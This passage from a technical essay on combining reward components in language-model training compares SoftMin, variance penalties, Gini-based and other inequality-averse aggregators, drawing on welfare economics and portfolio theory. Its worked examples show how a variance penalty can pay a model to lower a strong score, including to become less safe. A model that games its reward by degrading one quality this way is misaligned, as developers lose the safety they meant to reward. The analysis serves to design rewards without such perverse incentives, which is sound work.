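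A developer who rewarded a model for a low inequality index would therefore directly reward levelling down. Subtracting an index from the mean can also reward it, depending on the index and its weight. An equally distributed equivalent already reflects both the level and the spread of the scores, so it doesn't need to be balanced against the mean.

Creedy's main point is that the choice of $\varepsilon$ can reverse a comparison. In the same population, cutting the lowest income from 5 to 4 and raising the next from 10 to 15 reduces measured inequality when $\varepsilon$ is below 1.55 and increases it when $\varepsilon$ is higher. He recommends checking a range of values before calling a tax reform progressive, and the same check would take little work for a reward formula.

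### Rescaling and shifting

Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 20. Economists who measure relative inequality hold that it stays the same if both incomes double, to 20 and 40, while those who measure absolute inequality hold that it stays the same if both people receive 10 more, giving 20 and 30. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* reports that most researchers favour the relative view, though others have proposed positions in between.

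Atkinson's index is relative, so multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the equivalent by 10 without changing any ranking. Adding a constant, however, can change the ranking. If X and Y both gain 1 on every component, they become (2.0, 1.9, 1.2) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The harmonic mean of X is now 1.61 and that of Y is 1.5, so X ranks above Y, although it ranked below Y before the shift. A developer who scores quality from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 therefore makes the aggregator more lenient, perhaps without noticing.

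The absolute counterpart comes from Serge-Christophe Kolm, who had also reached ideas similar to Atkinson's independently in 1969, as Aaberge (2017) records. Economists call it the Kolm-Pollak equivalent:

$$K = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\kappa x_i}\right)$$

Here $\kappa$ has the same role as $\varepsilon$. Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to $K$. The formula also works with negative scores, because $e^{-\kappa x}$ is positive for any $x$.

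Horton and colleagues used this equivalent to choose supermarket sites, applying it to the distances residents must travel. Because distance is a burden, they made $\kappa$ negative, which puts the equivalent above the mean. In one of their examples, four residents travel an average distance of 100. The equivalent is 124 when two of them travel 200 and the other two travel 0, and 143 when one travels 400 and the other three travel 0.

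They chose it partly because the ranking stays the same whether a planner measures a good or the corresponding burden. Atkinson's formula lacks this property. This property would also be useful in training, where a developer may count either the checks a response passes or the errors it makes.

### SoftMin is the Kolm-Pollak equivalent

For the normalized scores $z_1,\dots,z_M$ of one response, the SoftMin formula of Montero and colleagues is

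$$\text{SoftMin}_k(z) = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-k z_j}\right)$$

This is Kolm and Pollak's formula with $z$ in place of $x$ and $k$ in place of $\kappa$. As $k$ grows, its value moves from the mean, which GDPO uses, towards the lowest score. The value is never more than $\ln(M)/k$ above the lowest score.

For a simple comparison, apply it to the raw scores of X. With $k = 2$:

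$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{e^{-2.0} + e^{-1.8} + e^{-0.4}}{3}\right) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.324) = 0.56$$

With $k = 5$ the result is 0.41. X therefore beats Y at $k = 2$ but loses at $k = 5$, and the two tie when $k$ is about 3.

SoftMin is monotone. Montero and colleagues give the rate at which it rises with each score:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{SoftMin}_k}{\partial z_j} = \frac{e^{-k z_j}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{-k z_\ell}}$$

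These rates are all positive and add up to 1. The lowest score has the largest rate, but lowering a high score always reduces the average, even if only slightly.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that under the Kolm-Pollak formula, a person can lose at most $\ln(2)/\kappa$ for the sake of one other person's gain, however large that gain is. A plain average sets no such limit. If a response starts with two equal normalized scores and $\kappa = 2$, no rise in one score can make up for a fall of more than 0.35 standard deviations in the other. At $\kappa = 5$, the limit is 0.14.

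### Why not use Atkinson's formula directly?

Normalized scores average zero across the group, so some scores on a component must be negative unless every response gets the same score. *Comparing Two Non-Compensatory Composite Indices to Measure Changes over Time* (Mazziotta and Pareto, 2015) notes the same obstacle in official statistics, where standardized indicators cannot go into a geometric mean because it is defined only for positive values.

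Other values of $\varepsilon$ don't help. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the formula requires taking the square root of a negative number. At $\varepsilon = 2$ it gives a meaningless answer, because the harmonic mean of 1 and −0.5 is −2, which is lower than both. The index also divides by the mean of the scores, which may be zero. A developer could add a constant to make every score positive, but the size of that constant would then affect which response wins, as it did with X and Y.

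Montero and colleagues instead replace each score with its exponential, $u_j = e^{z_j}$, which is always positive. They then take the power mean of the $u_j$ with $p = -k$, and the logarithm of the result. Writing $\mathcal{M}_p$ for the power mean,

$$\ln \mathcal{M}_{-k}(e^{z}) = \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j e^{-k z_j}\right)^{-1/k} = \text{SoftMin}_k(z)$$

SoftMin is therefore the logarithm of Atkinson's equivalent, calculated on exponentiated scores with $\varepsilon = 1 + k$. This identity also explains why adding a constant to every $z$ doesn't change SoftMin's rankings. Adding it multiplies every $e^z$ by the same factor, which doesn't change Atkinson's rankings.

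It also shows that inequality aversion depends on the scale of measurement. As $k$ approaches zero, the power mean of the $u_j$ approaches the geometric mean, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1$. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the ordinary average of the $z_j$. The same aggregator is therefore averse to inequality in $e^z$ but indifferent to inequality in $z$, so a developer can't use a value of $\varepsilon$ from a survey about incomes to choose $k$.

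Rescaling does affect SoftMin. If X and Y are marked out of 10 instead of 1, they become (10, 9, 2) and (5, 5, 5), and SoftMin at $k = 2$ gives X 2.55 and Y 5. Y now wins, although X won at the same $k$ on the smaller scale. Horton and colleagues correct for this by dividing their aversion parameter by a number that reflects the typical distance. In training, group normalization has a similar effect.

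### The Gini form and the variance penalty

The Gini coefficient $G$ is the most familiar measure of inequality. It equals half of Corrado Gini's mean difference, the average gap between all possible pairs of incomes, divided by the mean income. The economist Amartya Sen proposed multiplying the mean income by $1 - G$ to measure welfare.

For X, the gaps between the three scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8. If we count each pair in both orders and also pair each score with itself, there are nine pairs, with an average gap of 0.356. The Gini coefficient is 0.254, and Sen's measure is $0.70 \times 0.746 = 0.52$, slightly above Y's.

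Multiplying out the product makes its behaviour clearer. It equals the mean minus half the mean difference, and for three scores in rising order this is a weighted average:

$$\bar x\,(1 - G) = \frac{5x_{(1)} + 3x_{(2)} + x_{(3)}}{9}$$

The lowest score counts five times as much as the highest, but even the highest has a positive weight, so the measure is monotone. In this form it also works with negative scores, even though $G$ is undefined when the mean is zero. Rankings stay the same when the scores are rescaled or shifted, and no other inequality-averse formula discussed here has both properties. However, the measure has no parameter to adjust, and its weights depend only on the order of the scores, so a component that is lowest by 0.01 gets the same weight as one that is lowest by 0.8.

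The result also depends on whether the Gini coefficient includes the pairs in which an income is compared with itself, which some definitions leave out. With three scores, leaving them out raises X's Gini coefficient to 0.381 and lowers its welfare to 0.43, so Y now has the higher welfare. The weights become 6, 3 and 0, so the best score no longer counts. The choice hardly matters for a country, because in a population of a million the two definitions differ by one part in a million.

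The variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the component variance from the mean:

$$\bar x - \beta\,\text{Var}(x)$$

X gets 0.57 and beats Y when $\beta = 1$, but gets 0.45 and loses when $\beta = 2$. The formula works with negative scores, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change its rankings. Rescaling the scores can, because the mean grows in proportion to the scores and the variance in proportion to their square. Marked out of 10, X has a mean of 7 and a variance of 12.7, so the formula gives −5.7 when $\beta = 1$. This is below X's lowest score of 2, so it can't be an average of X's scores.

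The variance penalty is closely related to SoftMin. Montero and colleagues show that when the scores are close together,

$$\text{SoftMin}_k(z) \approx \bar z - \frac{k}{2}\,\text{Var}(z)$$

so $\beta$ corresponds to half of $k$. The approximation is good for X at $k = 2$, where it gives 0.57 against an exact 0.56, and worse at $k = 5$, where it gives 0.38 against 0.41. At $k = 20$ it gives −0.57, while SoftMin stays above the lowest score at 0.25. More importantly, SoftMin is always monotone and the variance penalty is not.

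The table collects the results. Y scores 0.50 on every row.

| Aggregator | Score of X | Negative scores | Rankings unchanged by | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | Yes | Rescaling and shifting | Yes |
| Atkinson equivalent (power mean) | 0.56 at ε = 1; 0.42 at ε = 2 | No | Rescaling | Yes |
| Kolm-Pollak equivalent (SoftMin) | 0.56 at k = 2; 0.41 at k = 5 | Yes | Shifting | Yes |
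| Mean × (1 − Gini), all nine pairs | 0.52 | Yes, as a weighted average | Rescaling and shifting | Yes |
| Mean − β × variance | 0.57 at β = 1; 0.45 at β = 2 | Yes | Shifting | No |

Every inequality-averse family except the Gini form can rank either response first, depending on its parameter. Whether X is better than Y depends on what the three components are, and the formulas do not include that information.

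### From people to components

Applying these formulas to reward components instead of people's incomes raises a new problem. Incomes can all be measured in dollars, and impartiality between people is a reason to treat their incomes alike. Accuracy and format scores have no natural common unit, and fairness doesn't require treating them alike. Statisticians who build composite indices for countries have faced this problem for decades.

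The best-known case is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme publishes for most countries. It combines life expectancy, education and income, after converting each to an index between 0 and 1. Until 2010 it was the arithmetic mean of the three. Since then it has been the geometric mean:

$$\text{HDI} = (I_{\text{life}} \times I_{\text{education}} \times I_{\text{income}})^{1/3}$$

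The UN dropped the arithmetic mean because it let a gain in income make up for a loss of health at the same rate, however bad health had become. In its technical notes, the UN calls this one of the most serious criticisms of the old formula. It also concedes that any index that rises with each of its components allows some substitution.

Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, agreed that the old formula was flawed but objected to the replacement. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011), he calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy under the new formula. The amount was about $9,000 per person per year in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's score. The implied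 value of a year of life was 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times higher.

This happens because the geometric mean treats equal percentage changes as equivalent. Suppose a country has a life index of 0.50 and an income index of 0.01. If the life index falls by a tenth, to 0.45, a rise in the income index from 0.010 to about 0.011 would offset this. With an arithmetic mean, the income index would have to rise to 0.06. The new formula was meant to stop a high income score from offsetting poor health, but in the poorest countries income was the weaker component, so the formula favoured income over health.

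According to Ravallion, switching to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. New upper and lower bounds for the components did not cause the drop by themselves, but different bounds would have made it smaller. This is another example of the shifting problem, because the choice of zero point determines which components are close to zero, where the geometric mean is extremely sensitive.

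In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) answered Francisco Rodríguez, who had defended the HDI by arguing that its implied trade-offs were irrelevant and that it was even incorrect to calculate them. Rodríguez also accepted that the old index was deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Ravallion found these positions hard to reconcile, and he seems to be right. If constant trade-offs are a defect, then trade-offs matter, and the new index's trade-offs are open to criticism too.

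The new index also valued schooling strangely. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) found that it valued extra schooling at many times its economic return, and proposed an alternative that still limited substitution. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* reports that the type of index he favoured gives more sensible trade-offs but less sensible rankings of countries. A developer who checks only which responses an aggregator ranks highest could miss the trade-offs it creates, which a model responds to in training.

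### A penalty for unevenness in official statistics

Italian statisticians took another route. The Mazziotta-Pareto index, which Italy's national statistics institute has used to measure well-being, starts from the mean $M$ of a region's indicators and subtracts a penalty for their spread. With $S$ for the standard deviation across the indicators, the index is

$$M - S \times \frac{S}{M} = M - \frac{S^2}{M}$$

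This is a variance penalty in which $\beta$ equals $1/M$, so unevenness lowers the index more when the average is low. Dividing by the mean makes the penalty grow in proportion to the scores, so multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. But the index needs positive scores, and adding the same number to every score can change the ranking. X gets 0.52 on its original scale. Mazziotta and Pareto first convert indicators to a range of roughly 70 to 130. If 0 becomes 70 and 1 becomes 130, X gets 107.9, which corresponds to 0.63 on the original scale, so the conversion removes more than half the penalty.

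On that range, the index departs little from the plain average in practice. Mazziotta and Pareto compared rankings of 21 Italian regions and provinces on health, income distribution, employment, education and greenhouse gas emissions. In 2004, an area's rank on their index differed from its rank on the plain average by a mean of only half a place. Umbria came 9th on the plain average and 10th on the index. It came 20th when areas were ranked by their worst indicator alone, because its emissions were high.

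Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) proved in *A new class of composite indicators* that the index is weakly monotone, meaning that it never falls when all the indicators rise by the same amount. It might still fall when only one of them rises. That may be acceptable to a national statistics office, since a region is unlikely to worsen its schools to even out its scores. But a language model in training can change one component at a time, and training reinforces any change that raises the reward, which could include making a component worse.

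## When does a variance penalty pay a model to lower a strong score?

A variance penalty pays a model to lower a score when that score is too far above the average of the same response. The coefficient β alone determines how far is too far. For a response with component scores $z_1,\dots,z_M$ and average $\bar z$, the reward is

$$R = \bar z - \beta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(z_j-\bar z)^2$$

Suppose one score $z_j$ rises slightly and the others stay the same. The average rises at a rate of $1/M$, and the variance changes at a rate of $(2/M)(z_j-\bar z)$. The change in variance is positive if the score was already above the average, because the scores move further apart, and negative if it was below. Multiplying the second rate by β and subtracting it from the first gives the slope of the reward:

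$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial z_j} = \frac{1}{M}\Big[1 - 2\beta\,(z_j-\bar z)\Big]$$

With a plain average, the reward has a slope of $1/M$ in each score. The penalty makes the slope steeper for scores below the average, which is its purpose, and flatter for scores above it. The slope reaches zero when a score exceeds the average by $1/(2\beta)$. Beyond that point the slope is negative, which produces strict levelling down, where the reward rises when the score falls even if nothing else improves.

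Montero and colleagues tested an explicit variance penalty alongside SoftMin, with β = 1 on medical prompts and β = 0.5 on scientific ones. With these settings, lowering a strong score increases the reward if the score is more than 0.5 above the response's average on medical prompts, or more than 1.0 above it on scientific ones.

Response X from the earlier comparison has scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, so its best score is 0.3 above its average. At β = 2, this gap exceeds the turning point of 0.25, so cutting the best score from 1.0 to 0.9 raises the reward slightly, from 0.447 to 0.449.

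### A safe but unhelpful answer

Imagine a response that scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, perhaps because the model refused a reasonable request. Its average is 0.6 and its variance is 0.16. If safety drops to 0.8 and helpfulness stays at 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.09. The two rewards are

$$R_{\text{safe}} = 0.6 - 0.16\beta \qquad R_{\text{less safe}} = 0.5 - 0.09\beta$$

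The less safe response lowers the average by 0.1 and the penalty by 0.07β, so it gets a higher reward once β exceeds about 1.43. Smaller reductions in safety raise the reward at lower values of β. Because the safety score is 0.4 above the average, a very small reduction raises the reward once β exceeds 1.25. At β = 1.3, reducing safety to about 0.97 raises the reward, but reducing it to 0.8 lowers the reward.

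With two components and the weaker score held fixed, the reward is highest when the stronger score exceeds the weaker by $1/\beta$. At β = 2 that gap is 0.5, so an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.2 gets its highest reward, 0.325, with a safety score of 0.7. A perfect safety score would reduce the reward to 0.280.

Raising the weak score always increases the reward more than lowering the strong one by the same amount. At β = 2, raising helpfulness to 0.4 lifts the reward to 0.52, while cutting safety to 0.8 lifts it only to 0.32. A model that can easily do either should therefore become more helpful. But training can reinforce only the responses that the model writes. If every response to a prompt scores 0.2 for helpfulness, and they differ only in safety, the less safe ones get a higher reward.

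Group normalization can then magnify a small difference. Suppose half the responses in a group have a safety score of 1.0 and half have 0.8. Their rewards differ by only 0.04, but their advantages under GRPO are −1 and 1, respectively.

### How large can β be?

A developer can rule out these cases by keeping β small enough that no score can reach the turning point. If scores run from 0 to 1, the furthest a score can be above its response's average is when it equals 1 and all the others equal 0. The average is then $1/M$ and the distance is $(M-1)/M$. The turning point must be at least that far away, so

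$$\frac{1}{2\beta} \ge \frac{M-1}{M} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta \le \frac{M}{2(M-1)}$$

The limit on β is 1 for two components, 0.75 for three and 0.625 for five. It approaches 0.5 as the number of components grows, so a β of 0.5 or less is safe for any number of components if their scores lie between 0 and 1. Above the limit, the penalty rewards levelling down for some combinations of scores, although a particular model may never produce them.

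The limit on β also depends on the scale, and must be divided by $S$ if scores span a range of $S$ instead of 1. A β of 0.5 is safe on a scale from 0 to 1, but with many components scored from 0 to 10, it is ten times too large for some combinations of scores. If scores have no maximum, no positive β is safe for every combination.

### Normalized scores punish rare successes

Normalization sharpens the problem because it gives a success a higher score the rarer it is. If a share $q$ of the group passes a criterion, the normalized scores for passing and failing are

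$$z_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} \qquad z_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

When one response in sixteen passes, the pass scores 3.87, which is far above almost anything else in the response.

Take a rubric of five criteria, and suppose a response has normalized scores of zero on four of them. A score of $z$ on the fifth gives an average of $z/5$ and a variance of $4z^2/25$. Subtracting the reward for failing from the reward for passing gives

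$$R_{\text{pass}} - R_{\text{fail}} = \frac{z_{\text{pass}} - z_{\text{fail}}}{5}\left[1 - \frac{4\beta}{5}\,(z_{\text{pass}} + z_{\text{fail}})\right]$$

The fraction in front is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. At β = 1, the bracket is negative when $z_{\text{pass}} + z_{\text{fail}}$, which equals $(1-2q)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, exceeds 1.25. This happens when $q$ is below about 0.235, so passing a criterion lowers the reward if fewer than about 23.5% of the group pass it. With β = 0.5, the threshold drops to about 11%.

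The table compares the variance penalty at β = 1 with SoftMin at k = 2 for a group of sixteen.

| Responses that pass | Variance penalty: pass | Variance penalty: fail | SoftMin: pass | SoftMin: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.63 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| 2 | −0.59 | −0.10 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.11 | −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.13 | −0.17 | 0.11 | −0.18 |
| 8 | 0.04 | −0.36 | 0.09 | −0.41 |

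In the first row, the only response that passes gets by far the lowest reward in the group under the variance penalty, but the highest under SoftMin. A plain average would give 0.77 for passing and −0.05 for failing.

This defeats the purpose of the penalty, which developers adopt to focus training more on the model's weakest criteria. A criterion that one response in sixteen passes is probably among them, but after normalization the penalty treats the rare pass as an excessive strength. If the conditions in the example held throughout training, a pass rate would tend to fall towards zero if it started below 23.5% and rise if it started above.

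These cases are stylized. A pass-or-fail criterion has a normalized score of exactly zero only when every response gets the same verdict, so the example describes a group of responses that get the same verdicts on four criteria and different verdicts on the fifth. The example also works only if the formula counts the four unanimous criteria, because dropping them would leave a single score with no variance to penalize.

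This result holds even if the other four scores aren't equal. Their spread adds the same amount to the variance whether the response passes or fails the fifth criterion, so only their average matters. At β = 1, the rare pass in the first row raises the reward only if the other four scores average more than about 1.18. A response one standard deviation above the group mean on all four would still lose reward by passing.

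The number of criteria makes little difference either. Rubrics in the medical and scientific experiments had 5 to 17 criteria. With 17 criteria and the other scores averaging zero, the threshold at β = 1 is 26.5%.

Some evidence suggests that scores often pass the turning point in real training. Montero and colleagues found that, during training with GDPO (the plain average), the standard deviation across each response's normalized criteria was about 0.6 for all three model sizes. At β = 1, the turning point is 0.5 above the response's average, which is less than one standard deviation. This doesn't show what the penalty does to a model over hundreds of steps, and models trained with it at β = 1 ranged from matching SoftMin to performing well below it.

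The limit on β is far lower for normalized scores than for raw ones. In a group of $G$ responses, the highest possible normalized score is $\sqrt{G-1}$ and the lowest is $-\sqrt{G-1}$. The range is therefore $2\sqrt{G-1}$, and the limit becomes

$$\beta \le \frac{M}{4(M-1)\sqrt{G-1}}$$

For five components and sixteen responses, this limit on β is about 0.08. At or below it, a response that scores at least as high as another in the same group on every component never gets a lower reward. The limit covers the extreme case where one response is the only one to pass one component and the only one to fail the other four. But even with the other four at zero, β must be below about 0.35 for a single pass in sixteen to raise the reward. Montero and colleagues tested two values, both higher than this.

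### What the approximation to SoftMin leaves out

As an approximation to SoftMin, with β equal to half of k, the variance penalty fails when a response has one very high score. Write $\delta_j$ for the distance of a score above the response's average. SoftMin's slope is proportional to $e^{-k\delta_j}$, which is always positive. The variance penalty replaces this exponential with the first two terms of its series:

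$$e^{-k\delta_j} \approx 1 - k\delta_j$$

When $k\delta_j$ is 0.1, the exponential is 0.905 and the straight line is 0.900. At 1, they are 0.37 and 0, and at 3, they are 0.05 and −2. The exponential approaches zero, while the straight line crosses zero and keeps falling. In the example with one pass in sixteen, $k\delta_j$ is about 6.2.

Only SoftMin never rewards strict levelling down, but a developer could treat the two formulas as interchangeable because Montero and colleagues named their method Reward-Variance Policy Optimization.

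### The economists' limit on disliking a lead

Behavioural economists ran into a similar problem when they modelled people who dislike unequal outcomes. In laboratory games, many people give up money to make a division more equal. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, explained this with a formula for a person's satisfaction with an outcome. For two players, where player $i$ receives $x_i$ and player $j$ receives $x_j$, it is

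$$U_i = x_i - \alpha\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

The parameter α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β (not the β in the variance penalty) measures how much they dislike being ahead. One more dollar gives a player who is ahead a net benefit of 1 − β.

At β = 0.5, the player is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the player is willing to throw a dollar away to reduce their lead. Fehr and Schmidt considered this very implausible and required β to be less than 1.

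A single limit works here because the penalty is proportional to the lead, so the next dollar adds the same penalty whether the lead is one dollar or ten. Variance squares the distances, so each further gain adds a larger penalty than the last, and a coefficient that is safe for small gaps fails for large ones.

The Gini form of welfare from the previous section, the mean minus half the mean difference, also has a proportional penalty. If a developer subtracts a multiple $\gamma$ of the mean difference instead, the slope for the highest score is

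$$\frac{1}{M} - \gamma\,\frac{2(M-1)}{M^2}$$

This is never negative if $\gamma$ is at most $M/(2(M-1))$. The limit has the same form as the variance limit for scores between 0 and 1, but it holds for scores on any scale, including normalized scores. The Gini form's multiplier of one half is below this limit for any number of components.

Fehr and Schmidt's restriction protects only a player's own payoff. They set no upper limit on α, so a player who is behind may pay to make the other player poorer. At α = 4, the player would give up a dollar to destroy \$1.25 of the other's money. This would be a poor model for a reward formula, even if it may describe how people behave, because a developer wants every component to be high. The formula must not reward lowering any component for the sake of equality.

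Computer scientists have since used this formula to train agents. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) placed five agents in video games where they collected apples. In one game, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean up pollution. In another, apples stopped growing back if the agents harvested them too quickly. Subtracting Fehr and Schmidt's penalties from the agents' rewards improved cooperation, with the strongest results at α = 5 and β = 0.05.

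That β is far below the original limit of 1, but the limit is also lower in this setting. The agents received rewards at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which each past reward gradually faded. An agent that stays ahead is penalized for the same apple at every step until that reward fades. If rewards faded by 5% per step, for example, the penalties for one apple would add up to about 20β, and the limit would drop to about 0.05. A coefficient that is safe in the original formula may therefore be unsafe after a seemingly minor change to how a system records its scores.

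### The same fault in finance

Investors have used the variance penalty since the 1950s, when Harry Markowitz proposed judging a portfolio by the mean and variance of its possible returns. The mathematics is the same, with equally likely outcomes in place of reward components. Economists noticed early that the method can rank less money above more.

*Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) gives a simple example. One investment pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. The second is never worse and is sometimes better. But with β = 1, the first scores 1.25 and the second 0.5625, because the larger top payoff adds 0.25 to the mean and 0.94 to the variance. The paper's threshold for this failure is the same as the one derived above, but it is written as $1/\theta$ above the mean because the penalty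 is $\theta/2$ times the variance.

The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch made a broader attack in 1969. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate it with two lottery tickets. Each loses 5 half the time. When they win, ticket A pays 25 and ticket B pays 45, so their means are 10 and 20 and their variances are 225 and 625. An investor who considers only the mean and variance might rate the tickets equally. With the penalty used here, they score the same at β = 0.025, and ticket A, the worse one, scores higher at any larger β. Borch argued that nobody could sensibly be indifferent between different pairs of means and variances, and warned students that the analysis "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice".

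David Baron replied in 1977 that the method makes sense for someone whose satisfaction with money follows a quadratic curve, $u(x) = 2ax - x^2$. This curve rises until $x = a$ and then falls. In the lottery example, an investor who is indifferent between the tickets has $a = 35$, so winning 25 is as satisfying as winning 45, since both are 10 away from the peak. Baron avoided this problem by excluding payoffs beyond the peak.

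Johnstone and Lindley accept the solution but point out that every possible payoff must be below the peak, not just the mean payoff. The same condition applies to each reward component. Even when the typical gap between scores is small enough to be safe, the penalty can still favor lowering one score that is far above the others.

The flaw also affects prices. Dybvig and Ingersoll (1982), in *Mean-Variance Theory in Complete Markets*, showed that if mean-variance preferences set every asset's price, and the market's return could go high enough, traders could make riskless profits. An asset that paid out only in the very best outcomes would have a negative price, so a trader would be paid to take it even though it could never lose money.

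Maccheroni and colleagues also show that a mean-variance optimizer can invest less in an asset when the asset's best return improves. In their example, a risky asset returns between 0.97 and 1.05 times the money invested, and a safe one returns exactly the amount invested. With θ = 10, the best mean-variance portfolio puts 208% of the investor's wealth in the risky asset, using borrowed money. Raising the risky asset's best return from 1.05 to 3, with its other possible returns unchanged, reduces the optimal investment to 6%. Training could similarly make a behaviour rarer if it occasionally produces an outstanding score on one component.

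### Removing the incentive

Maccheroni and colleagues repair the formula by capping high payoffs before calculating the mean and variance. For reward components, the cap κ is the solution of

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max(\kappa - z_j,\,0) = \frac{1}{2\beta}$$

The left side is the average amount by which scores fall short of the cap, with a shortfall of zero for scores above it. If all the scores are within $1/(2\beta)$ of their average, the cap doesn't lower any of them and the reward is unchanged. Otherwise, it lowers the highest scores just enough to bring them within that distance of the new average. The published version, *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean‐Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2009), states that no other monotone formula of this kind is closer to the original.

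Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, describe the repair as letting an investor set aside or give away part of a payoff. The repaired value is the highest mean-variance value the investor could reach this way. In training, the repaired formula would already include any gain from lowering a strong score, so the model would gain nothing by making its response worse.

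Dividing by the standard deviation can create the same problem as subtracting the variance. The Sharpe ratio, which investors often use, divides the mean payoff by the standard deviation. Equally likely payoffs of −0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 have a ratio of 0.81. Raising the best payoff to 2.4 lowers the ratio to 0.80, and then cutting it from 2.4 to 1.5 raises the ratio to 0.82. A developer who divided a model's average score by the spread across components could give the model the same incentive to lower a strong score.

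With the cap, a rare success is no longer a disadvantage. In the example of one pass in sixteen at β = 1, the cap is 0.625, and the reward for passing rises from −1.63 to 0.06, above the −0.06 for failing. But raising a score above the cap doesn't change the reward. In the safety example at β = 2, the cap is 0.7, so safety scores of 0.7 and 1.0 get the same reward. The model can then increase its reward by giving up that extra safety for a tiny gain in helpfulness. A response with a helpfulness of 0.21 and a safety of 0.71 gets 0.335, more than the 0.325 for scores of 0.20 and 1.00.

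Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, object to this indifference and propose a stricter repair. It relies on another way of writing the variance penalty, as the lowest value that an adversary can reach by choosing a weight $y_j$ for each score:

$$R = \min_{y}\left\{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} y_j z_j + \frac{1}{4\beta}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} y_j^2 - 1\right)\right\}, \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_j y_j = 1$$

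The adversary lowers the total by putting more weight on low scores, but the second term raises it as the weights become more uneven. The best choice is $y_j = 1 - 2\beta(z_j - \bar z)$, the bracket in the slope at the start of this section. The ordinary variance penalty allows negative weights, and a score with a negative weight reduces the reward as it rises. The cap of Maccheroni and colleagues is equivalent to requiring every weight to be zero or more. Wang, Chen and colleagues require every weight to be at least ζ, a number between 0 and 1.

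The table applies these formulas to a response with a helpfulness of 0.2, using β = 2, the corresponding k = 4 for SoftMin, and a minimum weight of 0.5.

| Formula | Safety 0.7 | Safety 0.8 | Safety 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | 0.325 | 0.320 | 0.280 |
| Capped variance penalty | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Variance penalty with minimum weight | 0.356 | 0.381 | 0.431 |
| SoftMin | 0.342 | 0.352 | 0.363 |

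Only the first formula rewards the model for becoming less safe. The last two always reward greater safety, but by different amounts. Raising safety from 0.8 to 1.0 adds 0.050 with the minimum weight and 0.012 with SoftMin. SoftMin's incentive keeps shrinking as the gap between the scores grows, while the minimum weight ensures that each component keeps at least half the influence it would have in a plain average.

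## Can a formula that never punishes a high score still favour mediocre answers?

Yes, it can. A monotone aggregator never increases the reward when a strong score falls and no other score improves. But it may add almost no reward when a strong score rises, and it may increase the reward when a strong score falls a lot and a weak one rises slightly. In either case, an even, unremarkable answer can receive a higher reward than an answer with one outstanding quality.

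When SoftMin with k = 2 combines five normalized scores, a response that is three standard deviations above the group's average on one component and exactly average on the other four gets 0.111. A response that is 0.12 standard deviations above average on all five gets 0.12, so it ranks higher. A plain average would give the first response 0.60 and the second 0.12.

### The ceiling on an outstanding score

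Under the minimum, raising any component except the lowest adds nothing. SoftMin always adds something, but the total it can add is limited. If one component scores $z$ and the other $M-1$ score zero, the formula becomes

$$\text{SoftMin}_k = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(\frac{(M-1) + e^{-kz}}{M}\right)$$

As $z$ grows, the exponential vanishes and the value approaches

$$\frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(\frac{M}{M-1}\right)$$

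For k = 2 and five components, this ceiling is 0.11. The first standard deviation adds 0.095, the second 0.014 and the third 0.002. If the other scores are unequal, the ceiling is still 0.11 above the SoftMin of those scores.

| Components | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 17 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

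On medical prompts, Montero and colleagues raised k steadily from 0.5 to 2 during training. For a rubric of five criteria, the most that one outstanding score could add therefore fell from 0.45 to 0.11.

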